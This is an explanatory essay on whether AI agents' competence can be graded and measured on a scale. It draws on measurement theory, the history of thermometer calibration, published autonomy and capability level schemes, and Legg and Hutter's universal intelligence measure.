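# Minimum viable agentic competence: can the ability of AI agents be graded on a scale and measured?

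## Agentic competence and what it takes to measure it

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take many steps towards completing a task. While a chatbot stops after replying to a question, an agent can search files, run programs, read the results and use them to choose its next step, sometimes for hours. Agentic competence is how well an agent can bring such tasks to an acceptable result without human help. Developers and customers already talk as if competence comes in degrees, and they rank one agent above another. It is less clear whether these degrees form a scale, as degrees of temperature do, and what would give the points on that scale their meaning.

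An agent might be asked to repair a fault in a program it has not seen before, such as an online calendar that shows some meetings an hour late. Given the users' report and the program's files, the agent finds the code that converts time zones, writes a small test that reproduces the fault, changes three lines, and discovers that the change has broken something else. It keeps trying until the program's tests pass or it gives up. SWE-bench, a well-known collection of test tasks, consists of real faults of this kind from public software projects. David Rein, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, discusses SWE-bench in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025.

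A rival agent could be better in several ways. It might complete longer repairs that take a programmer days. It might find faults that few programmers could find, or handle other kinds of task, such as reconciling a company's accounts. It might do only the same tasks as the first agent but fail less often, or do them without the hint about time zones that the first agent needed.

These improvements need not happen together. Rein gives the example of 2025 models, which could solve mathematics olympiad problems that almost nobody can, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Agents with the same failure rate can also differ in consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and computed a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs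 that succeed on a task. If one agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, while another has an even chance on every task, both succeed 50% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any of them.

Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates across 15 models rose over two years, but reliability improved only slightly. Their definition of reliability includes consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the ability to predict one's own failures. They describe reliability as independent of capability, which is a little too strong because an agent that always succeeds must also be consistent. But agents with similar, middling success rates can differ greatly in reliability. They left safety out of their overall reliability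 score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure, such as an agent deleting the database on one of 100 attempts to repair a calendar.

### Competence and its neighbours

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. The definition at the head of this section is deliberately plain, and it implies that a score belongs to the model and its harness together. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and budget. The same model will look less competent in a harness that cannot run the calendar's tests. *Defining AI Agents* describes one response to this problem, the Holistic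 Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents through a single shared harness on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). This makes the comparison fairer, but each score still reflects both the model and the harness.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated competence from knowledge with a task that required almost no knowledge and no planning. Models received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, they were given one word and had to report the running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer directly, without working through intermediate steps, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

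If each step succeeds with probability p and errors cannot be corrected, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. It falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The models did worse than this formula predicts because they became more likely to err when their context contained their own earlier errors. In the 2025 results, models that reasoned before answering avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in one go. The experiment shows that a system can have all the knowledge a task requires and still fail to finish it. It is weaker evidence about the calendar, where most of the work is deciding what to do and recovering from mistakes.

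Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human involvement, and it depends partly on the people who deploy the agent. The calendar agent could propose its three-line change and wait for approval, or it could install the change overnight; its skill would be the same. For this reason, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A weak agent that runs a simple, narrow job unsupervised has more autonomy than a capable agent that must consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the same distinction in a governance scheme, in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs how much autonomy it may have but does not determine it. A test of competence therefore has to hold human involvement fixed, usually at none, because if a person steps in halfway, the result measures the agent and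 the person together.

How strongly a system pursues its goal is another separate property. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. To measure it, they divide the agent's improvement over random action by the improvement it would achieve if it made full use of its skills, which they estimate from separate tests of each skill. In one of their tasks, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, using a noisy measuring tool. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. An agent that builds a 16 cm tower when its measuring skill would allow 17 cm scores one half. A less skilled agent that also builds a 16 cm tower scores 1 if that is the best it could do.

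The numbers in that illustration are invented, but the effect is real. Most models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. The opposite confusion is also possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. A success rate alone cannot distinguish an agent that lacks a skill from one that has it but doesn't use it. This distinction hardly matters to the owner of the broken calendar, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to predict what the same model would do in a better harness.

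"Minimum viable agentic competence" is not an established technical term. "Minimum viable" echoes the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that customers can actually use. Here the phrase means the lowest point on a scale at which an agent can complete a stated kind of task unaided to a usable standard. For the calendar, the task might be fixing faults in programs of moderate size, and the standard might be a repair that the program's maintainers would accept. The minimum changes if either the task or the standard does. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets a different minimum, for whether a system counts as an agent at all. It requires a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour over several steps, and some lasting awareness of the environment's state, all of which a system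 could have without ever repairing a fault.

### What kind of scale?

A "lowest point on a scale" presupposes a scale, and scales differ in what their numbers can be used for. The classic account of these differences grew out of a dispute over whether human sensation could be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, and by 1940 its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, which Stevens classified by how far the numbers could be altered without making the scale less useful.

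An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, which can be renumbered in any way that keeps the minerals in the same order. An interval scale also has equal steps. Celsius is an interval scale because the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the rise from 20 to 30. But its zero is a convention, so 40 °C is not twice as hot as 20 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 104 and 68, a ratio of about 1.5. A ratio scale adds a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, those temperatures are about 313 and 293, so the hotter is about 7% higher, and that ratio stays the same when the unit changes.

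| Scale | What the numbers record | Harmless changes | Example from heat | Claim it would license about agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Warmer or cooler to the touch | B is more competent than A |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | Changing the unit, moving the zero | Celsius | C is as far above B as B is above A |
| Ratio | Order, equal steps and a true zero | Changing the unit | Kelvin | B is twice as competent as A |

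Treating an ordinal scale as an interval scale can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose assessors grade agents from 1 to 4 on two kinds of task, and the grades show only order. One agent earns 1 and 4 and the other earns 3 and 3, so the second has the higher average. The top grade could be renumbered as 9 without changing the order of the grades. The first agent's average would then be 5, higher than the second's 3, although neither agent's performance has changed.

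Stevens did not want to outlaw such averages, which he admitted are often fruitful, and he thought intelligence tests were ordinal scales trying to approximate interval ones. Statisticians have objected to stricter uses of his scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who apply it, for instance in designing statistical software, ignore both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. It is safer to use the scale types to check what a claim means than to forbid particular calculations. For example, anyone who writes that an agent has "doubled" in ability should explain what zero ability means on the scale they are using.

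A scale also needs an anchor, something outside the scores that gives its points their meaning. An agent that solves 62% of a task suite (a fixed collection of test tasks) would have scored higher if the tasks had been easier. The Celsius scale was anchored to the freezing and boiling points of water. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, observe that such reference points rest on consensus, and see no objection in principle to choosing some for mental abilities. They choose the human population. In the simplest version of their scale, a question that one person in ten worldwide could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they start with results from school and cognitive tests and ask a language model to adjust them for differences between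 the test-takers and the world population.

Romero and colleagues consider the result a ratio scale, but its zero is set at questions that nearly every human can answer, which may still require considerable ability from a machine. A scale could also be anchored to human working time, as in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human hours, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.

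### How thermometers got their fixed points

Nobody has a good theory of agentic competence, but the history of the thermometer suggests that a scale can be anchored before there is a theory of what it measures. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells that history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman graduated thermometers by a private standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, lists the fixed points that people proposed in those years, including the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

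Checking that butter always melts at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer, but a thermometer has to be calibrated against temperatures already known to be fixed. Chang argues that people escaped this circle in stages, each correcting the one before. They began with the feel of hot and cold, then used thermoscopes, which were fluid-filled instruments without a numerical scale. Thermoscopes showed only whether one thing was warmer than another, and so gave an ordinal scale. That was enough to rule out the worst candidates for fixed points, and people could then assign numbers to the rest.

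Even water did not boil at one steady temperature. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a 1750s thermometer by George Adams, instrument-maker to George III, that marks two boiling points: about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". Instruments by the best makers disagreed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit, according to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*, one of Chang's companion pages. The Genevan physicist Jean-André De Luc tried to isolate pure boiling by removing the air from his water, which meant shaking a flask for four weeks. The purified water reached 112.2 °C and then exploded into steam, so purifying it had made boiling a worse fixed point.

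The Royal Society's committee of 1776, which included De Luc and Henry Cavendish, settled the matter with a new procedure: hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water, in a closed vessel, where the reading barely varied. Cavendish had a theory of why the steam's temperature was so steady. De Luc did not believe it, and proposed that they get on with the tests "without dwelling on causes", as University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* recounts. More decisive experimental support came 65 years later. Meanwhile, physicists were still proposing rival accounts of what heat is, three of which the NYU notes date to 1799, 1820 and 1843. Around 1880 John Aitken found that the steam point had stayed fixed because ordinary air contains dust, and that steam in dust-free air can cool below that point without condensing.

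So a repeatable procedure can come before a theory. But two good fixed points do not guarantee that the degrees between them are equal. De Luc tested whether they were by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and comparing the temperature he calculated with the one his thermometer showed. According to the NYU notes, on a scale of 80 degrees from ice to boiling, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer. His calculation assumed that heat averages out evenly when waters mix, which also needed to be justified.

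Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, raised the thermometer story with Rein and tentatively wondered whether agents might be similar, with messy detail producing regular behaviour at a higher level. But agents, unlike water, can be changed by retraining between measurements. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists this among the special difficulties of measuring AI, along with performance that varies with context and capability that can be observed only indirectly. An anchor for agents would need checking far more often than the steam point did.

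Grading agents on a scale raises three questions. The first is whether it is possible to rank them at all when one agent can complete longer repairs and another can handle more kinds of task. The second is whether the steps on the scale are equal, so that the same rise in score means the same gain in ability at the bottom as at the top. The third is whether it is possible to set a minimum score that separates agents fit for a given job from those that are not yet fit.

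## Scales made of named levels

The simplest way to grade agents is to name a series of levels, describe the systems that belong at each, and decide which description fits each agent. The better scales also include a test that a system must pass to enter a level. These scales are ordinal, so a higher level means more of some property, but on many scales that property is not competence.

### What the driving levels grade

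Several AI scales imitate SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its six levels. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 a single automated system assists the driver, and at Level 2 several automated functions work together while the driver stays engaged. A Level 3 car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under certain conditions, and a Level 5 car never needs one.

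Each of these descriptions divides the work between a person and a car, without covering how smoothly the car brakes or how often it crashes. A good Level 2 car might drive better than a slow, clumsy Level 4 shuttle on a fenced campus, and better steering will not raise the car's level while its driver still has to watch the road. Level and skill do tend to rise together, because a sensible manufacturer waits until a car drives well before removing the driver, but that link comes from the manufacturer's judgement rather than the standard.

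### Ladders of performance

Google DeepMind's ladder does grade performance. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed it in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Many people had treated AGI as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. OpenAI's Sam Altman had given up that view by 2024, when he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

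Morris and colleagues replaced the single scale with a grid. One axis is performance, with the levels No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system is comparable to an unskilled person. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The other axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. They classified the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso and the chatbots of 2024 as general and Emerging.

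The percentiles define these levels by human performance. They also fix the order of the levels on any single task, since a system that beats 90% of skilled adults also beats half of them. But someone must still decide who counts as a skilled adult and which tasks a general system must perform. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Locating the 90th percentile also requires robust comparisons with human performance, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later DeepMind paper co-written by Morris, acknowledges that existing efforts lack them.

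OpenAI's five stages, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The stages don't use percentiles. Their names refer to different kinds of thing, because a chatbot is a product, reasoning is an ability, and an organisation is a group with a division of labour. Systems may not reach the stages in this order. For example, a system might help scientists invent things by suggesting experiments but fail at most tasks that require it to act by itself.

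### Ladders of autonomy

Morris and colleagues kept autonomy on a separate scale, where AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. Other researchers have based entire scales on autonomy. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. In their example, an agent with the same tools is asked at each level to explain the economic impact of generative AI. At the third level, it might ask the user what the report should look like. At the fourth, it picks a format and asks for approval, and at the fifth, it delivers the report without asking.

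Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to agents in general. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by researchers at ExxonMobil, grades how much autonomy an organisation allows an agent.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does | *Separating Capability from Permission*: what humans do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such level | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | No such level |
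| 1 | Operator: directs the work | Automates a single task | "Hands on": call the agent for each task |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Automates a range of tasks while a person stands ready to take over | "Instructions on": ask for advice and do the acting themselves |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | "Eyes on": supervise the agent's actions |
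| 4 | Approver: resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | "Mind on": set goals and limits but do not approve each step |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | Does all tasks without oversight | "Mind off": set policies in advance |

The scales look alike, but the same label can mean different things on each, so a buyer who sees "A3" on a product sheet needs to know which scale it refers to. At A3 on ExxonMobil's scale, an agent's actions need human approval, a way to reverse them, or some other means of limiting the damage. On the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at A3 carries out consequential actions by itself within set bounds, and an agent that must wait for approval is at A2. The paper states that its levels are not universal.

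ExxonMobil's researchers use a second scale for capability alongside their scale for permission. C1 is a tool such as a pattern-recognition model, and C2 is an adviser. C3 is a "junior operator" that completes tasks defined by humans. C4 is a "senior operator" that plans its own work from a goal, and C5 is a "plant manager" that monitors and adapts a whole operation. An agent's capability level sets the highest permission it can receive, and a risk assessment may then lower that permission.

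One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It diagnoses the cause of a gap and starts a repair by coordinating specialised agents, so the researchers rate the system C4, although each agent is only C3. They run it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. They rate this one C3, but it may only give advice (A2) because equipment of the wrong size cannot be swapped once it is down a well.

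Only the capability ladder concerns competence, and its criteria for each level are loose. A C3 agent is able to complete tasks, but the definition doesn't include a success rate, so one assessor could accept an agent that completes three tasks in ten while another requires nine.

Feng and colleagues do include a required success rate in their proposed test of autonomy, but the test then measures something other than autonomy as they define it. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches the required rate on all the main ones. If it falls short, a standby user gives more and more help until it succeeds, and the agent's level depends on how much help it needed. A weak agent therefore receives a low level, even though Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. The least help an agent needs to meet a fixed standard is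 worth knowing, but it is closer to a measure of agentic competence than of autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents separately on autonomy (A), efficacy (E), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G). Efficacy combines an agent's power to change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The four grades form a profile. Waymo's self-driving car has the profile A.4, E.4, GC.4, G.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 when it can use tools. Neither ranks above the other overall, because the car is higher in autonomy and efficacy but lower in generality. AlphaGo's profile is A.3, E.1, GC.2, G.1, which does not show that it could beat the best human players. The profiles are meant to show what oversight an agent may need, and they are better suited to that than to comparing skill.

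*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades whether a system acts without being asked. Its levels, numbered from 0 to 5, are Dormant, Responsive, Conditioned, Contextual, Self-Directed and Sovereign. Presgraves applies them to seven dimensions, including memory over time, use of the environment and goal formation, and scores each dimension once while the system is engaged with a user and once while it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, which requires it to remain active for reasons arising from its own internal state when there are no prompts, schedules or outside events to trigger it.

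Three task agents, including Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, averaged 2.29 to 2.43 while engaged but 0.57 to 1.86 while idle. An agent can be excellent at its assigned tasks and do nothing between them. Apple's Siri scored 1.71 while engaged and ChatGPT 1.57, though few people would consider Siri more competent.

### An attempt to calculate the level

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tried to replace verbal descriptions with measurable conditions. The title refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. His Autonomous AI Scale, or AAI, has ten axes:

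- Autonomy: how many actions the agent takes without interruption.
- Generality: the share of task families in which it reaches a set quality.
- Planning: the depth of the plans it completes.
- Memory: how well it retains and retrieves information over time.
- Tool economy: how widely and successfully it uses tools, even after their interfaces change.
- Self-revision: how much it gains from changes it makes to itself.
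- Sociality: how much several coordinated agents improve on one, given the same resources.
- Embodiment: how reliably and safely it controls a robot.
- World-model fidelity: how accurate its stated probabilities are.
- Economic throughput: how many tasks of adequate quality it completes per dollar.

Each axis has a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U. A raw result r becomes a score of (r − L) / (U − L), limited to the range 0 to 1. If a baseline agent covers 20% of the task families and a team of experts covers 80%, an agent that covers 50% scores 0.5 for generality. Chojecki suggests a well-tuned language model as a typical lower anchor and an expert team as the upper one, and wants both fixed for each leaderboard period. If the organisers later adopt a newer model as the baseline, an unchanged agent will score lower. Elsewhere in the paper he sets the upper anchor near the median well-educated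 adult, which would generally be easier to match than an expert team.

The ten scores combine into an index, a weighted geometric mean:

index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Each x is a score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. By default, self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5 and every other axis 1. Because the scores are multiplied, an agent with uneven scores gets a lower index than ordinary averaging would give it. With two equally weighted axes, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give an index of 0.6, while scores of 1 and 0 give 0. Other averaging rules could rank the same agents differently.

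The index does not determine the level by itself. Each level has its own entry conditions, which Chojecki calls gates.

| Level | Main entry conditions |
|---|---|
| AAI-0, fixed automation | Autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted work, almost no planning, zero self-revision |
| AAI-1, agentic language model | Autonomy of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks, planning of at least 0.3, three or more tools with 60% success under mild changes, zero self-revision |
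| AAI-2, self-improving AI | Self-improvement for seven days in at least one domain, and at least 80% of the original index kept through a week of changing interfaces without human repairs |
| AAI-3, "baby AGI" | Self-improvement at a preset rate in several domains, planning of at least 0.7, sociality of at least 0.5, project memory over 30 days, and a useful new tool that the agent found and installed itself |
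| AAI-4, full AGI | Parity with human professionals in every task family, planning of at least 0.9, sociality of at least 0.7, sustained self-improvement, and costs competitive with expert teams |

A fifth level, for superintelligence, requires the agent to beat groups of human experts by a clear margin. Chojecki also guards against false credit for self-improvement. In his example, an agent changes how it indexes information and its retrieval score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while an unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period. The agent gets credit for the difference in gains, 0.04. For AAI-3, he also removes the tool the agent installed, to check that the gain disappears with it.

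These rules are explicit, which makes their faults easy to find. The autonomy axis counts uninterrupted actions up to a cap, whether or not they lead to success. If the cap is 100, an agent that repairs a program in 20 actions scores 0.2 before normalisation, while one that takes 100 aimless actions and fails scores 1. A larger problem is that AAI-0 and AAI-1 both require a score of zero for self-revision, and a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. A simple scripted bot and a far more capable agent that never alters itself therefore both have an index of zero.

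Chojecki's own table gives these two kinds of system indices of 0.13 and 0.40, which contradicts his formula. He states clearly that the axis scores in that table are synthetic, invented to show what a report might look like. His planned test suite, OWA-Bench, existed only as task descriptions, so the paper places no real agent on the scale. The paper also contains a theorem that an AAI-3 agent will reach AAI-5 after using a finite amount of resources. But the proof assumes that every axis keeps improving at or above a fixed rate until it passes its threshold, and the main doubt is whether real agents would improve this way.

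Chojecki's December 2025 follow-up, *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, replaces the index with a list of scores, one for each family of tasks, so strength in one family cannot hide weakness in another. Each score is the agent's worst result on any set of tests in that family. The levels also changed, since AAI-2 meant self-improving AI in November, but his December example of it was a broadly capable assistant with moderate autonomy and short memory.

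### An agent that programs well and books badly

An agent might complete programming projects that take a skilled person a week but often fail to book a trip with two connecting flights. On DeepMind's grid, it could be a narrow Expert in programming but only Emerging as a general system. Both grades are sensible, but describing the agent takes two of them, and will take more if its abilities are also uneven within programming.

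Under Feng and colleagues' test, the agent's level depends on the task suite. It is at level 5 if the suite contains only programming, and drops to level 4 or below if the main tasks include travel. ExxonMobil's capability ladder gives advanced programming agents as its example of C4, because they can plan from a goal. Booking a trip also requires planning from a goal, so an assessor who focuses on the agent's travel record might choose a lower level. The company avoids this difficulty in practice because each system it describes was built for one kind of work.

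Chojecki's planned suite includes one set of tasks that requires the agent to build and maintain a small software product for thirty days, and another that includes making reservations on websites whose layout keeps changing. The agent's level depends less on success at either than on whether it improves itself. An agent that doesn't improve itself stays at AAI-1, however good its programs are. One that improves itself only in programming, and meets the other conditions, could reach AAI-2 and still be unable to book a trip.

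Two careful raters could therefore disagree about this agent without either making a mistake, but how often raters disagree in practice is largely unknown. Presgraves scored all six of his systems himself, five of them from documentation, and reports that agreement between raters is unknown. His highest scores, 3.71 engaged and 3.86 idle, went to Airi, a companion system that he discloses he developed. Airi runs partly on a timer, which he treats as a source of computing time and not as a schedule. A rater who rejected that distinction would lower the affected idle scores from 4 to 2. Presgraves also warns that his averages assume equal gaps between levels, which nobody has established. ExxonMobil's researchers leave to future work the question of how much assessors' judgements vary. Testing this would take little effort, since several people could independently rate the same agents from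 the same evidence.

Whether an agent can skip a level depends on what the scale grades. A company can build a Level 4 taxi without ever selling a Level 3 car. This is not a flaw in the driving levels, because they describe how a person and the car share the work. But if a higher level is supposed to mean greater competence, an agent that reaches it should also meet the conditions of every lower level. This is always true of DeepMind's percentiles on a single task, but it is not guaranteed across tasks. The agent in this example, for instance, passed a week-long programming task but failed an errand.

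Chojecki's gates break the rule even as written, since AAI-1 requires zero self-revision and AAI-2 requires more than zero. An agent that improves itself slightly but cannot maintain its performance through a week of changing interfaces fits no level. He could fix this by allowing any amount of self-revision at AAI-1. The programming agent's uneven abilities are a harder problem, because no rewording will put its programming and its travel booking at the same level.

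### Why people keep using levels

Levels can be useful in rules even if they only put agents in order. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, cites the driving levels as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five user roles and demands stricter controls at higher levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly suggest periodic review for agents at A.1, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent at A.4. Such rules need only a boundary that people can recognise, and safety frameworks use capability thresholds in much the same way.

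Short verbal descriptions also suit the people who apply them, who at ExxonMobil include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers. The researchers chose five levels as a compromise between detail and ease of use. They did not tie the levels to particular models or benchmarks, because these soon go out of date. The wording can therefore last for years, but each rating depends more on the assessor's judgement.

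Levels serve these purposes best when they grade permission, because an organisation decides what an agent may do and can write the decision down, whereas competence has to be tested. A manager who wants the faulty calendar program repaired needs to know how often an agent has completed repairs of that kind. She learns little from hearing that it runs at A3, or even that it is a "senior operator".

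## Combining many tasks into one number

An agent that is good at programming but bad at making bookings needs at least two grades. Combining them into one requires deciding how much each kind of task counts. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to settle this mathematically, before measuring anything, by proposing a definition of general ability that covers every task a computer could set.

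### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and identified a common core, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe every task as an agent sending actions to an environment and receiving observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar if it is right and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

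The universal intelligence of an agent, written π, is a weighted sum over environments, written μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1, and the sum includes every environment that meets the cap and that a computer program could generate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

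Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, and intelligence tests count that as correct, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation.

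The measure penalises specialised agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would do, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

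Nobody can calculate the sum, because it has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, including some that keep running with no sign of whether they will finish. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggest estimating the score by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test, a problem they describe as "not straightforward".

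### Why some weights are necessary

It might seem fairer to treat all problems equally. The argument against doing so has four steps:

1. An overall score gives each task a weight. Leaving the weights out gives every task the same weight.
2. If all possible problems have the same weight, every method has the same average score.
3. A score that ranks methods must therefore count some problems more than others.
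4. Different weights can produce different rankings.

The second step is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Legg and Hutter credit to David Wolpert. To see why it holds, suppose an agent sees the first four digits of a five-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the fifth. Of the 32 possible strings, two begin with 0101, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, and the same is true of every other beginning. An agent that looks for patterns predicts the fifth digit correctly in 16 of the 32 strings, and so does an agent that always answers 1. Looking for patterns helps only if strings with patterns are more common than the rest or count for more.

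Some critics took the theorem to show that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. They are right, but this means their measure can rank agents only because it favours simple environments.

A more practical objection is that nobody needs an agent for all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to find. A company can weight tasks by how often they come up in its own work. Those weights are easy to defend, but a travel agency and a software firm would choose different ones and might rank the same two agents differently. The choice of weights would matter less if agents that did better at one kind of task usually did better at the others, which only testing can establish.

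### The choice of reference machine

Human preferences can still enter a measure that weights environments by program length, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that serves as the language. Any such machine can simulate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines lengthens a description by no more than the length of the translator. That difference is small relative to a long description, but a 20-bit translator can still change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

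Hutter later helped show how large the effect could be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) begin with AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible universal intelligence on a given machine. They construct an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. Then they choose weights that give this environment, say, 99.9% of the total. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the measure still counts as universal. AIXI scores no more than 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With similar constructions, they can bring any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

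Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural. A natural machine might behave better, but nobody has managed to define one. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable way to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. Another option is to require short translators to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that any well-behaved class of machines must exclude those that assign arbitrary weights, which narrows the options but doesn't determine which machine to use.

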